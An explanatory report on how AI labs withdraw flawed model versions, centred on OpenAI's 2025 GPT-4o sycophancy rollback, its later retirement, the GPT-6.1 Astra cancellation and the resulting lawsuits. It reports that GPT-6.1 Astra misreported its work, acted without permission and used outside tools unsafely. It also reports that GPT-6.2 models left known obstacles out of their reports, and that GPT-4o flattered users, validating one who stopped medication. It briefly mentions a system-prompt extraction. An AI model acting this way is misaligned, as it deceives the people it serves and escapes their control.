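# Accountability and remedy after an AI lab withdraws a flawed model version

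## What it means to withdraw a model version

AI companies sometimes withdraw a released version of a chatbot because it flatters people into bad decisions, insults them, falsely accuses them of crimes or fails to perform its tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI began replacing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, three days after finishing the rollout. Withdrawing a version stops it from doing more damage, but the company often decides for itself whether to also tell the people affected, explain the failure or compensate them for their losses.

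### How a hosted chatbot changes

Most people use a chatbot that its maker hosts. The model runs on the company's computers, and the user's app or browser only sends text and shows the reply. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how it responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes a new version for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This produces a different model version, which may keep the same product name. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates of this kind, all under that name.

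Three other layers shape what the user sees. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message. Settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Ordinary software surrounding these stores the conversation and determines how much of it to send back to the model at each turn.

A fault in any layer can look to the user like a worse model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had faults in all three in spring 2026, mainly in its programming assistant Claude Code. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March. On 26 March it shipped a bug that repeatedly discarded the record of the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between the model's actions at 25 words. One evaluation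 later showed a 3% drop from prompt changes of this sort. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface that outside software uses, had none of these problems.

Companies can make such changes without telling anyone. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Some model names are meant to refer to changing versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a model called "chat-latest", and the company regularly replaces the version behind that name, most recently on 24 November 2026. But companies can also choose to tell users about changes. Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a dialogue box inside the product, and when OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in two models in September 2026, it advised developers to rerun their tests and retry any affected work.

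A company can undo a change quickly once it has decided to. OpenAI altered GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on the Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. But the three Claude Code faults lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Anthropic seems to have spent most of that time noticing the faults, tracing them and deciding what to do. It could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, its own tests did not reproduce the reported problems, and the bug alone took more than a week to track down.

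### Rollback, retirement, suspension, shutdown

"Withdrawal" covers several acts. In a rollback, the company replaces a new version with an earlier one, and users keep a working service. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw.

A retirement permanently ends access to a version, usually in favour of a successor. Labs also call this "deprecation", though they define the word differently from one another. At OpenAI, a deprecated model is still available but the company has announced its retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses the word for a model that new customers can no longer get. OpenAI gives developers at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. These periods suit the orderly replacement of a working model. OpenAI's do not apply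 where safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement, so a developer who has built on a dangerous version cannot count on them.

A feature suspension switches off one ability, such as making pictures of people, and leaves the rest running. A full shutdown takes the model away without replacing it. Companies can also stop short of all four kinds of withdrawal. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that work while a model is in service, describes a range of increasingly severe responses, from slowing access, to suspending a single customer, to retiring a version with notice, to closing the whole platform. It found that four vendors each offered only part of such a range.

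A full recall is a withdrawal under rules that also require notice to the people affected and a remedy for them, so none of this amounts to one.

### Copies that nobody can call back

Everything so far assumes that the company controls every running copy. Some developers instead publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that no one can then roll back all the existing copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can release a corrected version, but users must choose to adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for everybody at once.

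*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer can no longer do with each downloaded copy: monitor use, limit or revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. A developer that cannot see who is running its model also cannot notify them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that if a developer later judges a published model unacceptable, only the wider ecosystem can respond. They therefore want developers to take precautions before release. Their example is GLM-5.3, whose developer let vetted security partners test it first and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

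### The "deployment corrections" proposal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, was an early attempt to plan for withdrawals. It takes the routines security teams use for computer break-ins and adapts them to AI models already in use. The proposal covers only hosted models and is aimed at catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of several million deaths. Its example scenarios are invented.

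They sort the possible corrections into five types. A lab can restrict who uses the model, by blocking particular users or admitting only those on an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model. It can reduce the model's capabilities, for instance by filtering outputs or shortening the text it can handle at once. It can forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes applications. Or it can shut the model down, which ranges from removing it from the market to deleting it. A lab can also combine these. For example, it could keep a dangerous new model available to emergency services while moving everyone else back to the previous generation.

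The work runs through four stages.

- In preparation, the lab decides what would trigger a correction and who has the authority to order one. It writes into its contracts that it may restrict the model, and agrees fallbacks with customers who could not safely lose it: an older model, conventional software or human operators.
- In monitoring, it watches usage data, user reports and the news, and sorts real incidents from false alarms.
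- In execution, it alerts government agencies and other labs where necessary, contains the problem and then repairs the cause. Containment can fail. If a user has already circulated a design for a pathogen, disabling the account does not bring the design back.
- In recovery and follow-up, it decides whether to restore the model, notifies customers, considers remedies, and reviews both the root cause and the reasons why earlier checks missed it.

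The authority to withdraw a model matters because delay allows more harm. In one scenario, a model has been hijacking other users' requests since one in the morning. The head of the security team shuts it down before dawn, without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

Safety-critical customers, such as developers of mental health apps, should hear about a withdrawal first and learn what they can switch to. For individual subscribers, a public announcement, an email and a website update may be enough. As a remedy, individuals might get credits for lost time, while commercial customers might get money for business losses if their contracts provide for it. O'Brien and colleagues want labs to work out these costs before release, so that the expense does not discourage them from withdrawing a dangerous model.

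The paper stops short of recommending remedies for downstream applications and their users, for whom it says "best practices for refunds and remedies are unclear". This leaves out many people, since anyone who uses a model through another company's product is a downstream user. The remedies it does describe make up for lost service, and it proposes none for people harmed by the model's answers.

The proposal also depends on labs being willing to act against their own interest. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had yet become part of many other products. They worry that companies will hesitate more once a shutdown would break customers' systems and send those customers to a less careful competitor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and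 colleagues, 2025) lists deployment corrections among the unsolved problems because shutting down or altering a model conflicts with keeping it stable for the services and research that rely on it.

Some of these terms have since appeared in company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chip-maker NVIDIA naming rollback and discontinuation as possible responses to misuse. But *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, still described incident playbooks for AI, including rollback to a version known to be safe, as something organisations could develop.

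### Six questions to ask of a withdrawal

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that the harm a system causes can remain after the system is stopped. It draws on two older systems that sorted people for institutions, one of them well documented. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, about two years after the algorithm was last used, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments. The other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped after finding that it marked down women. Amazon published no postmortem (an account of what went wrong, why the company missed it and what will change), and nobody independent audited the tool, so outsiders cannot tell how it affected the company's hiring. The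 paper is conceptual and neither case involves a chatbot, but withdrawing a chatbot likewise does not in itself provide redress to the people it harmed.

Together with the stages that O'Brien and colleagues describe, this suggests six questions.

1. How fast did the company contain the flaw? The time from release to discovery counts as well as the time from discovery to reversal.
2. Whom did it notify? A message to each affected person is worth more than a blog post that they may never see.
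3. What did it explain? O'Brien and colleagues ask for a review of the root cause, but they would share the findings with industry partners, not necessarily with the public.
4. Did anyone apologise, and to whom? Their framework has no such step. The question belongs here because an apology acknowledges that the company wronged someone, which a technical explanation need not do.
5. What did the company offer, and to which people? A remedy may be a repair, a refund, a correction, practical help, or compensation, meaning money for harm suffered as distinct from a return of the price.
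6. Who outside the company checked the explanation and the repair? O'Brien and colleagues would ideally involve auditors and outside testers before a model returns to service.

A rollback makes outside checking harder because it withdraws the model version an investigator would want to test. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring models, and it has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models for the long term. Deleting a dangerous model, the most drastic correction in the 2023 proposal, would also destroy the evidence.

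### Who has a claim

Paying customers who lost service have the simplest claim. They have a contract, the company has their billing details, and a refund or credit roughly matches what they lost.

Users harmed by a model's outputs, for example after following a chatbot's advice, gain little from a refund of their subscription fee, and may never have paid one. They need compensation or help, but the company may not know they were harmed.

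Outsiders harmed by a model's outputs never chose to use the product. A chatbot may generate text accusing a person of a crime, or a degrading picture of them, in response to a stranger's request. They have no account the company could use to reach them, and they may want the material corrected or removed before they want money.

Withdrawing a version also harms some users, because people build their work around a particular version and some grow attached to its manner. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI disrupted people's work in 2025 when it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once, and that it restored several of them after complaints. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retirement has "costs to users who value particular models", and Anthropic offers such users guidance on moving to a new one. Their interests can conflict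 directly with those of people harmed by a model's outputs, because restoring a version also restores its flaws.

Product liability is an important legal route for people hurt by a model's outputs. It makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, generally even to people who did not buy them. A design defect is a flaw in the design of a whole product line rather than a fault in a single item, so a design claim against a chatbot company would challenge how it built and trained the version it served to everyone. A failure-to-warn claim would argue that the company did not give users adequate warnings or instructions about a risk it knew or should have known about.

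## OpenAI's GPT-4o: the rollback of April 2025 and the later retirement

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. In April 2025, after users complained about the model's behavior, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with almost anything they wrote. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, which drew complaints from users, and returned it to paying customers within about a day. OpenAI finally retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

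### Five days in April

OpenAI had some warning before the update. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that OpenAI was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

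The new version went out a month later.

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts sending the update to users.
- Friday 25 April: It finishes the rollout. Altman announces on the social network X that the update has "improved both intelligence and personality".
- Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April: Users post examples of absurd praise while OpenAI watches early usage and feedback. By Sunday the company has decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changes the system prompt as a stopgap.
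- Monday 28 April: OpenAI begins restoring an earlier version. The teams that work on ChatGPT gather in a makeshift war room in San Francisco to find the cause.
- Tuesday 29 April: The restoration finishes, and at around this time OpenAI publishes a short statement.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI publishes a much longer postmortem.

When a user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were alarming. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, records the reply to a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." In another case, after an hour of conversation, the model began to insist that the user was a divine messenger. These are users' own reports,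 and at least one came from a deliberate test, so they show what the model could produce but not how often.

Sunday night's stopgap changed only the system prompt. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change. The old version included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new version included one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, also said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI did not rely on the new wording for long. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, warned Goldman that such an instruction might teach a model to avoid only obvious flattery.

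### How the training went wrong

In its postmortem, OpenAI traced the fault to how it rewards a model during training. Its engineers usually prepare many small changes, test each separately, and then combine them into a new version. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone.

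During training, OpenAI scores each of the model's answers by combining several reward signals, and it decides how much each one counts. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether users like it, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath replies.

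A simplified example shows how an extra signal can change what a model learns. Suppose the score for an answer is

score = (a × quality) + (b × approval)

where a and b are the importance of each signal and add up to 1. An honest answer to someone with a bad business plan gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval. A flattering answer gets 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.54, so training favours honesty. If both are 0.5, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70, and training now favours flattery. Neither answer has changed, and nobody has told the model to flatter. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.)

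OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on it probably added to the sycophancy. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The company called all this an early assessment and did not say what the primary signal measured.

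OpenAI's short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. A person who asks whether to quit a job, for example, may click thumbs-up on an encouraging reply long before finding out whether quitting was a good idea. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the teams in OpenAI's war room had identified the same cause, concluding that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

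### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before releasing an update, and most of them gave this one good marks.

The update scored well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its launch approval process.

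OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model, and also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. The tests were not designed to catch much of the harm from flattery, which can affect users with no malicious intent, such as someone who sincerely wants approval for a delusion.

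OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users receives the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. It had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, including one that employees called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it each day. But people like flattery, so a test based on users' approval favors a flattering model. The training had also relied on users' approval, so the A/B test repeated its mistake instead of exposing it.

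The least formal check caught the problem. OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge how it feels, a step known inside the company as a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off. One member recalled that it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. In its postmortem, OpenAI described the decision as "the wrong call".

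The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Both accounts could be true if nobody raised those discussions in the formal review, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch look less like an oversight.

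OpenAI also had less excuse than a company facing a new kind of fault, because its own Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law added that OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before release ten days before the update, and that the Financial Times had reported large cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. Neither fact shows that a longer review would have caught the fault in HH. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the release. The postmortem uses "we" throughout and does not identify who did.

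### The version that OpenAI restored

The company replaced HH with a version from late March that employees called GG. In its first statement, it described GG as having "more balanced behavior". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was among the recent updates Altman blamed when he publicly called ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

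The rollback removed the most extreme sycophancy but left a milder form in place. GG, the version OpenAI restored, was again the default chatbot for hundreds of millions of people a day. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until it launched GPT-5 in August, more than three months later.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and several families have sued. The newspaper did not tie these cases to particular versions, and some of the conversations began before the April update, HH, existed, so an update that lasted five days cannot have caused them all. Withdrawing it therefore could not have fully solved the problem, which affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for the quick reversal.

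Experts doubted from the start that a rollback would be enough. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### What OpenAI told and offered its users

OpenAI published both statements on its website. In the first, the company wrote "We fell short" and thanked the people who had spoken up. In the second, it admitted that it had made the wrong decision and communicated badly. Neither contains an apology to people who had received harmful replies.

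OpenAI's two accounts are very different as technical explanations. The first gave a general cause and some plans in a few paragraphs. The developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" and then welcomed the second, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI disclosed both its mistaken decision and its technical error within a week of the rollout.

OpenAI automatically restored the earlier version for all users, which repaired the product without requiring anyone to make a claim. It also pointed people to custom instructions, an existing feature that lets users tell ChatGPT how to behave. It announced no refund, compensation or help for people who had acted on bad advice.

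Neither OpenAI statement mentioned contacting users individually. The company had acknowledged that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns. Three months later, a Georgetown Law brief was still asking how, if at all, OpenAI had told the people who had those conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT praised on 26 April for giving up medication could reopen the conversation in May and read the same praise. A notice attached to conversations from those few days would have reached this person, but also many people who had received only harmless compliments, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

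OpenAI has offered users compensation when the loss was easier to measure. In September 2026 many paying subscribers had to wait for access to a new model, GPT-6 Astra. ZURB's *OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra then locked out paying users* reports that Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" and that another manager offered subscribers one reset of their usage allowance for each day they went without access. Extra usage is an obvious way to make up for lost access, but not for a week of bad advice.

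No outside body checked OpenAI's explanation or its repair. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. The New York Times came closest, by interviewing staff whom OpenAI had not authorised to speak. Its reporting confirmed the main cause and revealed that the restored version was also sycophantic, but it came out seven months after the rollback.

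### The promises and the first year

Between them, the two statements contain a long list of commitments. The main ones were these.

- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do this even on the basis of testers' impressions, and even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
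- It would give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a version before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.
- It would collect feedback in a way that gave heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.
- It would let users choose among several default personalities, and it would explore "democratic" ways of gathering opinions on how ChatGPT should behave.

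The choice of personalities is the easiest to verify. By autumn 2025 customers could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

There is also good evidence that the product became less sycophantic. In October 2025, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that the model did significantly better in simulated crises, though it was still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Because these comparisons measure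 the finished model, they cannot show whether a bad result on a sycophancy test would now stop a launch.

The promise about long-term satisfaction looks less reliable. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI maintains that it seeks "healthy engagement" and that people returning to ChatGPT is a sign that they find it useful. That may often be true, but people had also returned more often to HH, and OpenAI had counted this in HH's favour.

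### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise to block a launch

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. It might have announced the model at its developer conference the day after the confirmation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

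GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to carry out long tasks with little human help, and it was less likely than earlier models to give up early. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two ways. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the newspaper's description of a model that was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services where this might be unsafe. These faults are more dangerous together, because a user may never learn of an action they didn't permit. Jain explained that OpenAI wants a model that persists when it meets an obstacle, but that persistence can lead it to do more than the user asked for.

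As of April 2025, OpenAI had mostly used its deception tests to track progress. In the postmortem it promised to make deception a reason to block a launch, and seventeen months later it cancelled a launch partly because of deception. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

However, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than the one OpenAI got wrong in 2025. According to Jackson, Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 2025, HH had scored well, and only the testers' unease counted against it. OpenAI promised to act on such unease even when test scores are good, but cancelling a model that scored poorly does not show whether it would.

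Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. On 17 November it published their test results in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety report that accompanied the models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the report's main findings. On most alignment tests, the two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, but they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work.

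OpenAI released a model that had regressed on one kind of honesty about its actions, soon after cancelling another, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a regression in the same area. The two decisions may be consistent, since Astra may have been much worse and its failure to ask permission also counted against it. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published a threshold for how much deception it considers unacceptable. It did disclose the released model's weakness at launch, as it had promised to do with known limitations.

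Jackson concludes more broadly that a private company should not be making this decision at all. OpenAI gains financially from having the best model on the market, and even if it behaves responsibly, its competitors may not. He also points out that on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which remained available, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Pearl takes a more relaxed view, arguing that GPT-6.1 Astra was a faulty product and OpenAI deserves credit for not shipping it. Jackson also thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but he objects that the public had to take the company's word for it, and must do the same for its plan to fix the faults in later versions built on the same base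 model.

### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. GPT-5 was safer, according to the Stanford and MIT comparisons, but many users found it cold, and some felt as if they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers. Altman later conceded that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things" in the launch.

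Some users who objected said they needed more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to a new model. Others preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", in OpenAI's words. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the same style as people-pleasing and says that some users had grown attached to it. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, so free users stayed with GPT-5.

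Users had 15 days' notice of the second and final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave on 13 February, along with several others. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that the company had announced the retirement of its GPT-5 models three months ahead. Developers also seem to have had more notice. An item in Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that OpenAI emailed them about three months before it withdrew one variant, chatgpt-4o-latest, from its API.

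OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying subscribers could choose a model, so the share among subscribers must have been higher. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT daily, even 0.1% is at least a couple of hundred thousand people.

According to OpenAI's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations stayed available but continued with a newer model, as did custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individuals. Enterprise and education customers can also turn on certain older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Individual subscribers, who included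 the people most attached to the model, had neither option.

The main remedy for users who preferred GPT-4o was a substitute. OpenAI said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a friendlier tone and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But it also retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, so anyone who had chosen that version as a replacement had to switch again.

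In its announcement, OpenAI accepted that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users", but it offered them no refund, and no support for people whose reaction went beyond frustration. Its own research suggested that some people would react more strongly. After launching GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time. The estimate covers attachment to the chatbot in general, not how people felt when a particular version disappeared.

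### A version that some people blame and others depend on

The trait that people missed in GPT-4o was close to the one OpenAI had effectively apologised for. HH won its A/B test because users enjoyed a chatbot that validated them. Paying customers who later asked for GPT-4o's warmth were expressing a similar preference, and OpenAI could not tell from their requests alone how much of that warmth was harmless.

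The case for removing GPT-4o quickly rests on safety. GPT-5 handled crises better, so each extra month of access to GPT-4o left some people in crisis with a worse response. Altman wrote of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", but mental health professionals told the New York Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that between 5% and 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

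Withdrawing a model can also hurt users, who may include some of the people the model itself had harmed. OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. This does not establish that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, the users who would find a sudden loss hardest probably include many who were already doing badly. OpenAI had seen a similar reaction before, when a change to the companion app Replika, then built on its technology, left users distraught. Many others used GPT-4o without any sign of harm and had ordinary reasons to want to keep a tool that suited them.

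GPT-4o was harder to retire than HH was to roll back because people had been using it for longer. HH had been available for only a few days, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on it, and OpenAI could remove it with little disruption to users. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months by August 2025. A long notice period helps people who depend on a version, but it also prolongs the exposure of people it may be harming.

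OpenAI's compromise in August did little to address this conflict, because restoring GPT-4o to subscribers made access depend on payment, which has little to do with whether a person is vulnerable. A more careful version might have kept the model only for existing users, with a fixed end date, warnings about its known faults and a way to get help. This would have resembled the approved-user lists that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for dangerous models.

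When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o, it cited low usage and better successors. The announcement did not mention safety, although OpenAI by then faced several lawsuits over deaths. It gave people who had been harmed by following the model's advice no indication that the model had ever been at fault. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available through the API, so other companies could continue offering it to their customers.

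## The lawsuits over harm from GPT-4o

OpenAI announced no compensation for people harmed in conversations with GPT-4o, and some of them, or their families, sued. Many of the suits in California's state courts are now part of one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The plaintiffs challenge GPT-4o as a whole, not only the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### Twelve cases in one proceeding

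In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide on 11 April, filed the first suit, naming OpenAI and Altman as defendants. On 6 November two legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs' central accusation in these seven suits was that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

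When related suits are pending in several California courts, a judge can assign them all to one other judge, who manages the exchange of evidence and the early rulings. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and may still have a separate trial. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought twelve cases together this way.

Five of the first eight cases concern people who died: Raine, Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions. Four more cases joined later. In one, First County Bank sues for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after months of conversation with GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide,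 and the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft as a defendant. The other three are *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. The judge left out a thirteenth case because he had no proof that its lawyers had given proper notice.

OpenAI supported the coordination. The Raines and First County Bank opposed it, and the order did slow their cases. It paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over and barred motions about evidence in the meantime.

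The claims are nearly the same in the first eight cases. The plaintiffs allege a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but need not prove that its maker was careless; a negligence claim does require that proof. The plaintiffs also bring a claim under California's law against unfair business practices. All five bereaved families also accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's criminal law against encouraging suicide.

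Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because the state court would be deciding much the same questions. He refused on 13 April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), his main reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about the danger to users than about the danger to people around them.

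In July 2026 the state proceeding included about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 4 August the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and warned them to cooperate (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). The Tech Justice Law Project and its partners filed four more suits in October and expect those suits to join the proceeding. Reports up to early December 2026 describe no trial and no ruling on whether GPT-4o was defective.

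### How the Raines plead their case

The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the Raines in October 2025, sets out their allegations in detail. OpenAI disputes the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

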